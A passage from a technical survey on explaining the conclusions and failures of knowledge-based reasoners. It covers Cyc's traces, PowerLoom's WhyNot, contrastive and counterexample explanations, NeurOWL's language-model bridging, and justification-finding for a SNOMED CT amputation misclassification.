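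Cyc explains a conclusion by listing the steps that led to it. If someone asks why the parent smiled, Cyc starts by stating that daughters are children and that people love their children, so this parent loves this daughter, and it continues from there to the smile. It builds the English from templates, one for each kind of relation, and uses further rules to join the sentences into a paragraph. Lenat and Marcus call the result somewhat stilted but readable. According to Panton and colleagues, there are two styles, one short but possibly ambiguous and the other precise but wordy.

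The explanation is an argument rather than a proof, because most of its statements are only usually true. For example, the parent might have toothache. When Cyc finds arguments on both sides, it ranks them using rules that it also stores. Lenat and Marcus describe a Spaniard named Fred who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria, in this example, speak mainly Basque. Cyc ranks the second argument higher because it is more specific. A user who can see both arguments may know something about Fred that changes the conclusion.

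Cyc does not attach a numerical certainty to most arguments. It once gave each statement a certainty factor, as MYCIN did, but Lenat found that dozens of people were making up figures for hundreds of thousands of rules. He had also seen builders of other systems adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Without such numbers, a long explanation can seem more certain than it is. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a conclusion can be right even if a step is wrong, but someone checking a long trace still has good reason to look for its weakest step, even if most steps seem fine.

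The trace shows the provenance of each fact and rule. If a fact came from a document, the user can open that document. Cyc's fact sheets, which collect information about a person, paper or event, record both the source document and who interpreted it, because someone can misread a correct article and produce a false statement.

If Cyc cannot deduce an answer, it can offer a conjecture. Suppose someone asks who presented a paper at AAAI-05, an artificial intelligence (AI) conference. Cyc has a rule that presenters at such conferences are AI researchers, and a fact that Michael Witbrock is one. It works backwards from these and suggests that Witbrock presented at AAAI-05. This doesn't follow from the rule, since most AI researchers did not present there. Cyc therefore labels it a conjecture in the explanation, where the user can confirm or reject it.

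Judging whether a conjecture is true takes some work if the user doesn't already know. In trials of a reviewing tool, Witbrock and colleagues found that people got through about four conjectures a minute when they could skip those they were unsure of, but only one a minute when the subject was unfamiliar and they had to look up the answer. Automatic checking could not replace human review, because when Cyc collected facts from the web and tested them itself, people judged only about half of them correct.

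A conjecture can be useful if it leads to a testable prediction. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had a list of statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them spurious. Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each link. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis and implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D. The researchers could check that prediction against the patient database without accepting any of the other steps.

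The clinic also tried using Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a pericardial window, an operation that drains fluid from around the heart. The system was meant to give its reasons for choosing each patient, which a doctor could then compare with the patient's record.

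### Steps that a specialised program supplies

Cyc could not do all this by general logical inference, because its language is too expressive for any known method to be fast. Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc stores each statement in its full logical language, but to speed up reasoning it may also store the same content in other forms, each suited to a specialised reasoner. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. To answer a question, it repeatedly runs the most efficient reasoner that can make progress, until it has an answer or runs out of time.

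Cyc's last resort was a general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any question. Lenat reports in a footnote that the staff noticed more than a million queries in a row had reached it over decades and timed out. They switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and he says the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. An engineer therefore can't assume that Cyc will find every conclusion that follows from its statements, and when a question gets no answer, the reasoners may be at fault.

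The specialised programs also change what a step in the trace means. Suppose Cyc concludes that Austin is in the Milky Way. Using general logic, it would have to go from Austin to Texas, from Texas to the United States, and so on through what may be dozens of links. One specialised program works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, so it finds the answer in a single lookup. The trace can then show one step in place of the whole chain. An engineer who doubts that step can still check the links in the browser, because each is an ordinary statement.

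Other steps have no chain of statements behind them because they come from programs, such as a reasoner that applies the quadratic formula or one that balances chemical equations. The trace shows only which program returned the result, so trusting the result depends on trusting the program. Some of these results are easy to check by substituting the solution back into the quadratic equation or counting the atoms on each side of the chemical one. A step may also come from an outside database. Cyc stores a description of what each column in the database means, so the engineer has to consider whether the data or the description is wrong.

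Cycorp calls a step of this kind an "HL support". By its definition, an HL support packages reasons that are "either impractical or impossible" to write out, and can stand for thousands or even millions of them. Only some HL supports are guaranteed to rest on stored statements. This is hard to reconcile with Lenat and Marcus's assurance that Cyc produces a *complete* trace, including the source of every fact and rule it used. The trace may well list every step, but where a program carried out the step, an engineer may have to read the program to learn why, as with the LISP code that chose drugs in MYCIN.

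CLASSIC's proofs avoided this problem, but they had to cover only a small language. Writing a separate explainer for each of 1,100 programs would be a much larger job, and engineers would have to update an explainer whenever its program changed.

The traces have also helped Cycorp create new specialised reasoners. When Cyc gets the right answer too slowly in a new field, the staff show its steps to people who do the same task quickly and ask how they avoid such cumbersome reasoning. In one chemical application, the experts had a special notation for equations, and the staff built a reasoner around it. Each new reasoner makes Cyc faster, but engineers may be unable to inspect its steps.

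### Who can check the knowledge base

Most of what is publicly known about these tools comes from Cycorp or from papers that Lenat wrote or co-wrote. Outsiders have seldom been able to test the claims. OpenCyc, a free version, gave access to only a small fraction of the knowledge base.

Yuxi Liu sees this as part of a larger failure. Liu's essay *Cyc*, written as an obituary for the project, concludes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc after 40 years, and that the company's secrecy and insularity have made matters worse. The extract in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the cost at $200 million for about 30 million statements. Liu adds that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks and that most of the open information about it was deliberately removed around 2015.

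Some former staff are also critical. One, who spent two summers at Cycorp writing statements and then programming, saw how Cyc did on real problems and became convinced that formal logic is a poor model of human thought. Another recalls a few big successes in narrow fields with plenty of data, but can't discuss most of them. Both were writing informally online, and neither wrote specifically about the browser or the explanations.

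Cyc could have had good tools for its engineers even if it failed to become generally intelligent. The secrecy matters more here, because it leaves the quality of the knowledge base unknown. If Cyc were open, a few outsiders could check 1,000 random statements. If 5% were false, they could be fairly confident that the rate for the whole knowledge base was between about 3.6% and 6.4%. They could check steps in its explanations the same way. As it is, a customer can follow the reasons for a particular answer but cannot find out how often such reasons are wrong.

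More than 50 researchers met in 2025 to discuss a possible open successor to Cyc. The resulting proposal, *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), calls for knowledge that people can examine and verify, with each formal statement paired with its source, which might be text, an image or a video. Two signatories, Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard, had earlier co-written Cycorp's own account of Cyc with Panton. The group wanted a nonprofit foundation to look after the resource and a permissive licence to avoid the barriers that had kept others from using Cyc. It also wanted benchmarks that test the steps and individual statements behind an answer as well as the answer itself, and suggested using Cyc's knowledge base to produce them.

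An openly licensed knowledge base would still have the difficulties of size and expressiveness. The group wants a language richer than those of today's large open knowledge bases, so its reasoners would probably need shortcuts like Cyc's, though anyone could read their code. The group also expects casual users to have trouble understanding a very large resource, and suggests using language models as intermediaries, with people reviewing what the models add.

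Upkeep may be harder still. Cycorp tried larger teams and found that they generally got less done in total, because the work lost coherence and there were more layers of management. Chaudhri and colleagues are counting on contributions from students, scientists and companies around the world. They propose shared conventions and separate modules for different contexts, but note that knowledge written in one formal language usually can't yet be used in another. An explanation that drew on modules in two languages would require translation between them.

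## WhyNot: explaining why a question got no answer

Cyc can list the steps that led to an answer, but it leaves many questions unanswered, and for those it has no steps to list. Chalupsky and Russ (2002) describe a tool for these cases in *WhyNot*. They built it at the University of Southern California as part of PowerLoom, a system for storing statements and reasoning with them, and then connected it to Cyc.

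PowerLoom answers a yes-or-no question with true, false or unknown. It assumes that its knowledge base is incomplete (the "open-world assumption"), so it answers "false" only when it can prove the statement false. Suppose the knowledge base contains the statements that Fred is a German citizen, that German is the national language of Germany, and that people speak the national language of their country of citizenship. PowerLoom will conclude that Fred speaks German. If someone asks whether he speaks French, it answers "unknown" because it can't prove that he does or that he doesn't.

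A large knowledge base can answer more questions than a small one, but it also gives people more to ask about. With 1,000 people and 100 languages, there are 100,000 questions about who speaks what, and nobody will have entered enough information to answer most of them. Engineers expect many of these questions to return "unknown", but find it frustrating when the system should have been able to answer.

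Explanations of an answer usually start from its proof, but a failed question has no proof, only a record of everything the reasoner tried. MYCIN could search such a record because it had only about 500 rules. Cyc had hundreds of rules for just the relation that places an object at a location, and the conditions of each rule could lead to more rules. To find out what had gone wrong, engineers had to read through the failed attempts by hand, which users without their training often could not do.

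Chalupsky and Russ list four causes of failure:

- nobody has entered a fact or rule that the answer needs;
- the reasoner is too limited to find the answer, or runs out of time;
- the question is at fault, because it uses a term the system lacks, doesn't express what the user meant, or contradicts a stored fact;
- a stored fact or rule is wrong, or the software has a bug.

A system can easily report an undefined term or an expired time limit. Most other failures look alike to the user, and several may occur together. WhyNot mainly searches for missing facts.

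### Proofs with gaps

WhyNot builds partial proofs of the expected answer, in which one or more conditions are unknown. The answer would follow if those conditions were true, so each one is a candidate for a missing fact. One partial proof is always available because it assumes the answer itself, for example by proving that Fred speaks German from the assumption that he does. To be useful, the tool has to rank the other partial proofs.

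In the published example, the knowledge base records that Fred, Phil and Susi are people and that Phil is Fred's parent. It lists the national languages of four countries and has four rules:

1. People speak the national language of a country they are citizens of.
2. People's native language is the national language of the country where they were born.
3. People speak their native language.
4. People speak the native language of each of their parents.

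PowerLoom answers "unknown" when asked whether Fred speaks German. WhyNot then finds these partial proofs:

| Score | What is missing | Why the answer would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.708 | Phil was born in Germany | Phil is Fred's parent, and German would be Phil's native language |
| 0.556 | Fred is a German citizen | Citizens speak the national language |
| 0.208 | Susi is Fred's parent, and Susi was born in Germany | German would be the native language of one of Fred's parents |

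By default the tool hides anything that scores below 0.3, so a user would see only the top two. The published output omits another obvious guess, that Fred himself was born in Germany, although the answer follows from it by rules 2 and 3. Chalupsky and Russ don't explain the omission.

A condition scores 1 if the system knows it is true, 0 if it is unknown and −1 if the system knows it is false. For a rule with several conditions, WhyNot takes a weighted average:

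score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The score of a condition is s, and its weight is w. The weights reduce the credit for conditions that are nearly always true. "These two things are different" has a weight of only 0.1, and "Fred is a person" also counts for less than an ordinary condition. If any condition is known to be false, the whole set scores −1. WhyNot also multiplies a conclusion's score by a factor that shrinks as the proof gets deeper, because a longer chain of partly supported steps is more likely to be wrong.

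The paper doesn't state the discount or the weight for "is a person". As an illustration, a weight of 0.25 for that condition and 1 for the others, with no discount on the rule nearest the question and a factor of 0.75 on the next, reproduces all three scores:

- For Fred's citizenship, the system knows that he is a person and that German is Germany's language, which gives (0.25 + 0 + 1)/2.25 = 0.556.
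- For Phil's birthplace, the same sum gives 0.556, which the discount cuts to 0.417. The system already knows that Phil is Fred's parent, so the average is (1 + 0.417)/2 = 0.708.
- For Susi, that link is unknown too, which gives (0 + 0.417)/2 = 0.208.

The top two proofs each lack one fact, but Phil's scores higher because the knowledge base already contains a larger share of the facts it needs. The score therefore measures how complete a proof is, not how likely Phil is to have been born in Germany.

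Before accepting a gap, WhyNot quickly tests whether the knowledge base already rules out the assumption. This test rejects a proof in which Fred is his own parent. It is deliberately shallow because, in a language this expressive, no procedure can always determine whether an assumption is consistent with everything else, and even an approximate check would be too slow. A large knowledge base under development is also often inconsistent, so a strict test might hide a useful clue.

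WhyNot also merges nearly identical proofs. If the question is whether Fred speaks French, one proof might assume that Phil was born in France and another that Phil was born in Canada. The tool gives one explanation for both, that Phil was born in some country whose national language is French.

### Searching Cyc in three minutes

An ordinary backward-chaining search drops a rule as soon as one condition fails. WhyNot has to check the remaining conditions, because the one that failed may be the missing fact, so it explores far more of the knowledge base. For example, if no parent of Fred is on record, the next condition might be that the parent is a person, which matches every person in the system. WhyNot looks for a more restrictive condition to check next, and drops the rule if there are still too many matches.

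On Cyc, some rules used up all the available time and WhyNot never reached the others. Chalupsky and Russ therefore gave each of the n rules that could lead to a goal 1/n of the remaining time, with any time a rule didn't use going to the others. With a limit of three minutes and 300 rules, each would start with 0.6 seconds.

The trial of WhyNot used a version of Cyc with over a million facts and more than 35,000 rules. It was part of a US defence research programme that aimed to let specialists such as microbiologists enter knowledge with little or no help from engineers. WhyNot ran as a separate program, fetched statements from Cyc as it needed them, and displayed its explanations in English generated by Cyc. One explanation took about 30 seconds the first time and under 5 seconds when repeated.

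That explanation was for the question "Can Anthrax lethally infect animals?" Cyc contained the fact that anthrax can lethally infect mammals, and a rule that whatever infects one type of host infects its subtypes, which would have covered sheep. WhyNot found the right part of the knowledge base and reported that the answer would follow if animals were a subtype of mammals. The question had failed because it asked about too general a type, not because a fact was missing. A user who added the suggested fact would have made all animals mammals in Cyc, including termites. Cyc already listed mammals as a subtype of animals, a strong hint that the reverse is false, but Chalupsky and Russ did not yet know how to make the tool use such hints reliably.

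Chalupsky and Russ judged WhyNot's speed acceptable because the alternative was slow manual debugging. The paper doesn't measure whether WhyNot helped people find more faults or find them faster. They expected such data once the programme had finished its evaluation.

### Explaining a "no" with a counterexample

In a less expressive language, a system can explain a failure more conclusively by giving a counterexample. For example, it can show that not every white wine is a Chardonnay by describing a possible white wine, such as a Semillon, that fits every statement in the knowledge base but isn't a Chardonnay. McGuinness generated such counterexamples for CLASSIC. Chalupsky and Russ point out that her method suits decidable logics, in which some procedure always ends with a correct yes or no. When a complete reasoner fails to prove that one class falls under another, the conclusion definitely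 doesn't follow. PowerLoom and Cyc lack that guarantee because their reasoners can miss conclusions that do follow.

A counterexample can be far too large to read. Alrabbaa, Hieke and Turhan (2021), in *Counter Model Transformation for Explaining Non-Subsumption in EL*, work with EL, a small description logic. Many EL reasoners build a counterexample during normal reasoning, but it includes every class in the ontology. In a small medical ontology, Alrabbaa and colleagues ask why Parkinson's disease doesn't count as a kind of progressive supranuclear palsy, a disease doctors can confuse with it. The full counterexample includes the patients and their diagnoses, which are irrelevant to the question.

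They define four ways to cut it down. One keeps everything about a typical case of Parkinson's disease, and another keeps everything about typical cases of both diseases. A third keeps the full description of the palsy but only those features of Parkinson's disease that the two share. The reader can see that both are neurological diseases that reduce mobility and involve the build-up of a protein, but that in the palsy the protein is tau and speech is impaired. The fourth and shortest version also omits that tau protein builds tubules, because the difference in proteins is clear without it.

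A counterexample proves that the ontology doesn't entail the conclusion, which a partial proof can't do. It is less helpful to an engineer who thinks the conclusion *should* follow, because it doesn't identify a statement to add. The engineer has to judge whether each difference is real or an omission. For example, Parkinson's disease often affects speech too, so that difference reflects an omission from the small ontology.

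### Why Alice and not Bob

People often ask why something failed when it succeeded in a similar case. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood et al., 2025) gives the example of a knowledge base for selecting interview candidates. Under its rules, qualified people with a journal publication get an interview, anyone who leads a group or has funding is qualified, and postdocs cannot lead groups. Alice has published in a journal, leads a group and has funding. Bob is a postdoc who has published at AAAI, a conference. Alice gets an interview, but the system can't conclude that Bob does.

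Two separate explanations would make a poor comparison. The system might explain that Alice got an interview because she has a journal paper and leads a group, and that Bob would have got one if AAAI were a journal and he had funding. Bob might then wonder whether the problem is the group or the money. A contrastive explanation uses one pattern for both people:

- in common: the person has published somewhere;
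- different: the place of publication is a journal, and the person has funding.

It follows from the knowledge base that every part of the pattern is true of Alice. For Bob, only the common part follows, and he would have an interview if the rest were true. Koopmann and colleagues put this into English as a statement that Bob's publication is not at a journal and that only Alice has funding. The knowledge base does not support a claim that strong. It lacks a statement that AAAI is a journal or that Bob has funding, but under the open-world assumption a missing statement may still be true. An engineer should therefore read each difference as a possible omission as well as a possible reason.

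Sometimes the missing part contradicts the knowledge base. If funding did not count as a qualification, Bob would have to lead a group, which a postdoc can't do. The explanation then includes the conflicting fact that he is a postdoc. Koopmann and colleagues prove that minimizing conflicts can make an explanation exponentially large, because avoiding them may require adding many new individuals. A difference with no superfluous parts is much easier to compute. Their prototype computes such differences, which typically contained one or two facts in tests on 81 knowledge bases. It averaged 3 seconds per explanation for the simpler language they tested and 9 for the richer one, but some explanations took over six minutes, and it failed to answer about 30% of the questions within ten minutes.

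Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, use a faster method. Suppose the system has concluded that a company hired Alice because she is qualified and publishes in machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence. To explain why it didn't conclude the same about Bob, the method:

1. finds a justification for Alice, a smallest set of statements from which her hiring follows;
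2. replaces her name with Bob's throughout;
3. checks which of the resulting statements are already in the knowledge base;
4. reports the rest as missing, along with any known facts that they contradict.

Bob is qualified too, so the explanation is that he doesn't publish in machine learning. On 41 knowledge bases, the program took 0.4 seconds on average and never more than 4 seconds. On average, one fact was missing, and 4% of the explanations conflicted with something already known. Mahmood and colleagues also define contrasts between classes, such as why Bob counts as a theorist and not as an expert in artificial intelligence, but they tested only contrasts between individuals. Both papers measured explanation size and computation time, but neither tested whether people understood the explanations better.

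Copying Alice's reasons makes the comparison easy to follow, but it can give Bob poor advice. In this knowledge base, working in artificial intelligence would also have made him an expert, and he might find that easier than publishing.

The method could help with Ana's case. Suppose another new cleaner, Ben, works in the library, and the safety officer asks why the system lists Ana as trained but not Ben. The contrast is that only Ana works in a laboratory. An officer who knows that neither has taken the course would have good reason to doubt that working in a laboratory is evidence of training.

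### Letting a language model propose the missing statement

WhyNot could not tell that "animals are a subtype of mammals" was absurd, because to a reasoner the names of classes are only symbols. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NeurOWL*, give that judgement to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. In their example, the ontology holds that every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, but nobody has entered that a pet cat is a cat. An engineer asks whether every pet cat is an animal. NeurOWL goes through these steps:

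1. An ordinary reasoner tries to prove the conclusion and fails.
2. NeurOWL looks for a class that could bridge the gap. It considers classes below "animal", and asks the language model whether a pet cat is a mammal and whether it is a cat.
3. The model accepts both. NeurOWL keeps only "a pet cat is a cat", since the other follows from it.
4. It returns this proposed statement together with the stored statements that complete the proof.

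If those candidates fail, NeurOWL tries the classes directly above "pet cat", then searches the whole ontology for a class in between. A separate program ranks the candidates by how well their names and positions fit, so the language model usually has to check only ten. As a last resort, NeurOWL asks the model directly whether the conclusion is true, and returns "false" if the model's answer is no. This "false" has no proof behind it, unlike PowerLoom's.

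Yang and colleagues removed statements from three real ontologies: FoodOn (food), the Gene Ontology (gene functions) and SNOMED CT. They then tested whether NeurOWL could distinguish the lost conclusions from false ones. Some false conclusions paired classes at random, and others used a class close to the right one. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when the program accepts false conclusions or rejects true ones. For the last column, every bridging class it proposed also had to be correct.

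| Ontology and type of conclusion | Random false conclusions | Near misses | Near misses, with correct bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodOn, simple | 0.960 | 0.845 | 0.683 |
| SNOMED CT, simple | 0.968 | 0.862 | 0.571 |
| Gene Ontology, simple | 0.834 | 0.766 | 0.486 |
| SNOMED CT, complex | 0.867 | 0.778 | 0.156 |
| Gene Ontology, complex | 0.756 | 0.672 | 0.131 |

A simple conclusion has the form "every A is a B". A complex one relates A to some member of another class, as in "every A affects some B". The search clearly helped with the simple conclusions. When Yang and colleagues gave the near misses from SNOMED CT to the same language model without the search, the model scored 0.733, and 0.324 with correct bridges.

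The near misses matter most, since an engineer is far more likely to ask about two similar diseases than about two unrelated concepts. For the simple conclusions from SNOMED CT, the published figures imply that NeurOWL accepted roughly 4 of 1,000 random false conclusions but about 240 of 1,000 near misses. Some of those near misses may have been true, because even the complete ontology can lack a valid conclusion. Yang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the near misses, and removed 81 that it judged valid or uncertain. NeurOWL still accepted nearly one in five of the rest.

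One published error involved a question about a fish of the mackerel family. NeurOWL proposed another fish from that family as the bridge, and the language model accepted it because the names and positions were so close. If an engineer had added the statement linking the two, the first fish would have inherited everything the ontology holds about the second. Every later proof that used the statement would have been logically valid, so checking the steps would not have exposed the error.

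NeurOWL can also break a proposal into smaller ones, which may be easier to check. In one example, it started with the claim that a certain carcinoma of the nasopharynx (the upper throat) is a disorder of the nasopharynx. After four rounds, it had produced a chain of five narrower statements, all correct. A specialist could review each one before adding it. Yang and colleagues hope to build NeurOWL into a reasoner for Protégé, where engineers could use it as they edit.

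The language model is given little more than the names of the classes, which is a serious limitation when the truth depends on local practice. If someone at Ana's university asked it whether everyone with a laboratory pass has had safety training, it might well accept this as plausible, as the person who wrote the rule did. The front desk staff would know that it is false, because they also give passes to cleaners who haven't had the training.

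## SNOMED CT: finding the statements behind a wrong medical conclusion

WhyNot and NeurOWL search for a missing statement. When a conclusion follows that should not, an engineer instead has to find the statements that produced it, which may be half a dozen among hundreds of thousands. A well-known case comes from SNOMED CT, a terminology for recording diseases, findings and procedures in electronic health records.

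According to SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*, SNOMED CT has more than 360,000 concepts and is used in more than eighty countries. The organisation's *Members* page lists 54 members, all government agencies or government-endorsed bodies. SNOMED International publishes a new edition every month. The latest on the US National Library of Medicine's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition*, is the November 2026 edition.

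Many SNOMED CT concepts have logical definitions, which a reasoner uses to infer when one concept is a kind of another. A hospital searching for patients with hand injuries can then also find those whose records mention only an injured finger. If the reasoner misclassifies a concept, such a search can return the wrong patients.

### How losing a finger became losing a hand

*Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, 2008) describes a version of SNOMED CT in which "amputation of finger" was classified as a kind of "amputation of upper limb". *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL* (Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn) reports the same error with "arm" in place of "upper limb". The detailed tests concern a shorter inference, from amputation of a finger to amputation of a hand.

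SNOMED CT uses a variant of EL, the small description logic in which Alrabbaa and colleagues built their counterexamples. EL can express "and" and "has some", but not "or", "not" or "has only". These limits let a reasoner work out the whole hierarchy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the ontology's size.

EL also has no way to express that a part of a part is a part of the whole. SNOMED CT's designers worked around this by giving each body part three classes:

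- HandE, the entire hand;
- HandP, anything that is a part of the hand but not all of it;
- HandS, the hand "structure", which covers both.

They could then place the finger under HandP, and the ordinary hierarchy would do the rest. In DICE, the intensive-care terminology, authors had confused "is a" with "is part of" by accident. Here the designers deliberately used one to stand in for the other. These are six of the twelve statements in Baader and Suntisrivaraporn's simplified example:

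```
(a)  AmputationOfFinger ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.FingerS
(b)  AmputationOfHand   ≡ Amputation ⊓ ∃site.HandS
(c)  InjuryToFinger     ≡ Injury ⊓ ∃site.FingerS
(d)  InjuryToHand       ≡ Injury ⊓ ∃site.HandS
(e)  HandP   ⊑ HandS ⊓ ∃part.HandE
(f)  FingerS ⊑ HandP
```

The symbol ≡ means "is by definition", ⊑ means "is a kind of", and ⊓ means "and". The expression ∃site.FingerS means "has a site that is a finger structure". The reasoner goes from finger to hand in four steps:

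1. By (a), an amputation of a finger is an amputation at some finger structure.
2. By (f), every finger structure is a hand part.
3. By (e), every hand part is a hand structure, so the amputation is at a hand structure.
4. By (b), any amputation at a hand structure is an amputation of the hand.

The same steps with (c) and (d) in place of (a) and (b) show that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. That conclusion is right because people describe a hurt finger as a hand injury, even though they don't describe losing a finger as losing a hand.

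Baader and Suntisrivaraporn repair this by using the entire finger in (a) and the entire hand in (b). A finger is still a hand structure, but it isn't an entire hand, so step 4 fails. Changing (a) alone would not help, since the entire finger is also a hand structure. Changing (b) alone would block this conclusion, but removing a fingertip could still count as amputating the finger.

Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues (2007), in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, had proposed the larger change of moving to a slightly richer logic that can express facts about parts directly and does not need the three classes. The 2008 paper doesn't report that SNOMED CT's editors adopted either repair. The editors still maintain a list of these triplets, and SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) records an update to it.

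### Deleting statements until only the cause is left

The four statements (a), (b), (e) and (f) form a justification for the false conclusion. For an ontology O and a conclusion c, a set of statements J is a justification if:

- J ⊆ O, so every statement in J comes from the ontology;
- J ⊨ c, so the conclusion follows from J;
- J′ ⊭ c for every J′ ⊊ J, so the conclusion no longer follows if anything in J is missing.

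A justification is "smallest" only in this last sense. Another justification for the same conclusion may have fewer statements.

Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, a survey of the field, gives the simplest way to find one:

1. Start with the whole ontology.
2. Take out one statement and ask the reasoner whether the conclusion still follows.
3. If it does, leave the statement out. If it doesn't, put the statement back.
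4. Repeat until every statement has had its turn.

The statements that remain form a justification. The method works with any reasoner, provided that adding a statement to the ontology never cancels a conclusion. Cyc's default statements don't meet this condition, because a new exception can overturn an earlier conclusion.

The method needs one test per statement, which is slow for an ontology as large as SNOMED CT. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn compared three ways of explaining the amputation error in the January 2005 release:

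| Method | Statements to search | Time to find the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Take out one statement at a time | 379,704 | unfinished after 24 hours |
| Take out half the statements at a time where possible | 379,704 | 26 minutes |
| Collect the relevant statements first, then halve | 57 | about half a second |

The second method splits the ontology in two and checks whether either half is enough to produce the conclusion. If so, it discards the other half in a single step. If not, it searches each half while keeping what it needs from the other. Finding a justification of nine statements this way takes about a hundred tests. If the search for the amputation error took about that many, each test lasted about 16 seconds. At that rate, testing nearly 380,000 statements one by one would have taken weeks.

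The third method starts from "AmputationOfFinger" and collects any statement whose left-hand side uses only names it has already reached. It then adds the names on the right-hand side and repeats until it finds nothing new. It treats a definition as two statements, one in each direction. In the twelve-statement example, it never reaches "Injury", so it leaves out (c) and (d), along with two statements about parts of the finger. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn prove that the collected set contains every justification for every class that the starting class falls under.

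The justification they found in SNOMED CT itself had six statements instead of four, because the real definitions are more complicated, but it showed the same misuse of the structure classes. They confirmed that it was the only justification by removing each of the six statements in turn from the collected set and checking that the conclusion disappeared every time.

The number of statements behind the amputation error was fairly typical. In a sample of 27,477 conclusions from the same release, justifications had about seven statements on average and 36 at most, and 78% had ten or fewer. Finding a justification took about a second on average and never more than ten seconds. So few statements were left once the program had collected the relevant ones that taking them out one at a time was faster than halving, averaging 0.67 seconds instead of 1.03.

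A trace like MYCIN's lists the statements the reasoner used, but it doesn't replace all this testing. It can include statements the conclusion doesn't need, and a reasoner normally stops at the first route it finds to the conclusion. Peñaloza explains that to find every justification, a reasoner has to explore every route, which means turning off many of the shortcuts that make it fast. A common compromise is to record one route, then delete statements from it and test whether the conclusion still follows. An early program of this kind ran out of memory on SNOMED CT after a few hours.

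### Two separate reasons for Ana's training

About two-thirds of the sampled SNOMED CT conclusions had only one justification. The others had at least two, which makes a repair harder, and the false conclusion that Ana has had safety training can show why. It followed from five statements: laboratory workers may enter (1), those who may enter hold a pass (2), pass-holders have had the training (3), Ana works in Lab 3 (4), and Lab 3 is a laboratory (5). Suppose the university's fire office now adds two more:

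6. Ana is a fire warden.
7. Every fire warden has had safety training.

The conclusion now has two justifications, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 7}. If a program tries removing the statements in numerical order, it can remove the first five, because 6 and 7 are enough to support the conclusion. It then has to keep 6 and 7, so it reports {6, 7}. If it tries removing 6 and 7 first, it reports {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Either way, it makes seven tests and finds only one of the two justifications.

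An engineer who has seen only the first justification may correctly decide that rule 3 is false and delete it. The system will still list Ana as trained, because no single deletion removes that conclusion, and the engineer may start to doubt that rule 3 was wrong.

To find every justification, a program can build a hitting-set tree, a method that Raymond Reiter published in 1987 for diagnosing faulty systems. It finds one justification, then makes a branch for each statement in it. On each branch, it deletes that statement and looks for another justification in what is left:

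```
{1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
|-- delete 1 --> {6, 7}
|                |-- delete 6 --> conclusion gone: repair {1, 6}
|                +-- delete 7 --> conclusion gone: repair {1, 7}
|-- delete 2 --> {6, 7}
|                |-- delete 6 --> conclusion gone: repair {2, 6}
|                +-- delete 7 --> conclusion gone: repair {2, 7}
+-- ... and the same for 3, 4 and 5
```

The program has to find the justification {6, 7} only once and can reuse it on the later branches, because none of the statements deleted there belong to it. A branch ends when the conclusion no longer follows, and the statements deleted along it form a repair. The tree has ten such ends, so there are ten smallest repairs, each with one statement from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and one from {6, 7}. The seven statements form 21 pairs, and deleting any of the other 11 would leave the conclusion in place.

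A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. A repair with no unnecessary deletions is a minimal hitting set of all the justifications. Kazakov and Skočovský point out in *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* that the justifications are also the minimal hitting sets of these repairs. A set that includes at least one statement from each of the ten repairs must contain either all of statements 1 to 5 or both 6 and 7, and these are the two justifications.

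Peñaloza also describes a variant in which the engineer marks some statements as trusted, and the program leaves them out of the justifications. If Ana's supervisor vouches for facts 4, 5 and 6, the remaining justifications are {1, 2, 3} and {7}. There are then three repairs instead of ten, and all three delete rule 7. Since Ana is a fire warden and hasn't had the training, rule 7 must be false.

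### When there are too many justifications to list

Suppose 20 steps lead from one class to another, and each step has two routes. A step from A to D, for example, can use "every A is a B" and "every B is a D", or "every A is a C" and "every C is a D". The whole chain takes 80 statements. But a justification can use either route at each step, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 justifications, each with 40 statements. Looking at one every second, nonstop, would take 12 days.

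Kazakov and Skočovský computed every justification for all 5,415,670 conclusions of the form "every A is a B" in the January 2015 release of SNOMED CT. One conclusion had 942,658 justifications. The computation took about 21 hours, an average of 14 milliseconds per conclusion, though the slowest took 17 minutes.

Their program takes the list of inference steps from a reasoner, labels each stored statement and carries the labels to whatever follows from it, instead of using a hitting-set tree. When a set of labels on the final conclusion contains a smaller set that also leads there, the program discards the larger one. It works on smaller sets first, so an engineer can see the shortest justifications without waiting for the rest. For Ana, {6, 7} would come before the other five.

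A computer can therefore sometimes produce a list of justifications too long for any engineer to read. It is more practical to look at their union, which contains every statement that appears in at least one justification, and their intersection, which contains the statements that appear in all of them. In the 20-step chain, the union is the 80 statements, which someone could read in an hour. No minimal repair will delete a statement outside the union, because such a statement plays no part in producing the conclusion. If the intersection isn't empty, deleting any one statement in it removes the conclusion.

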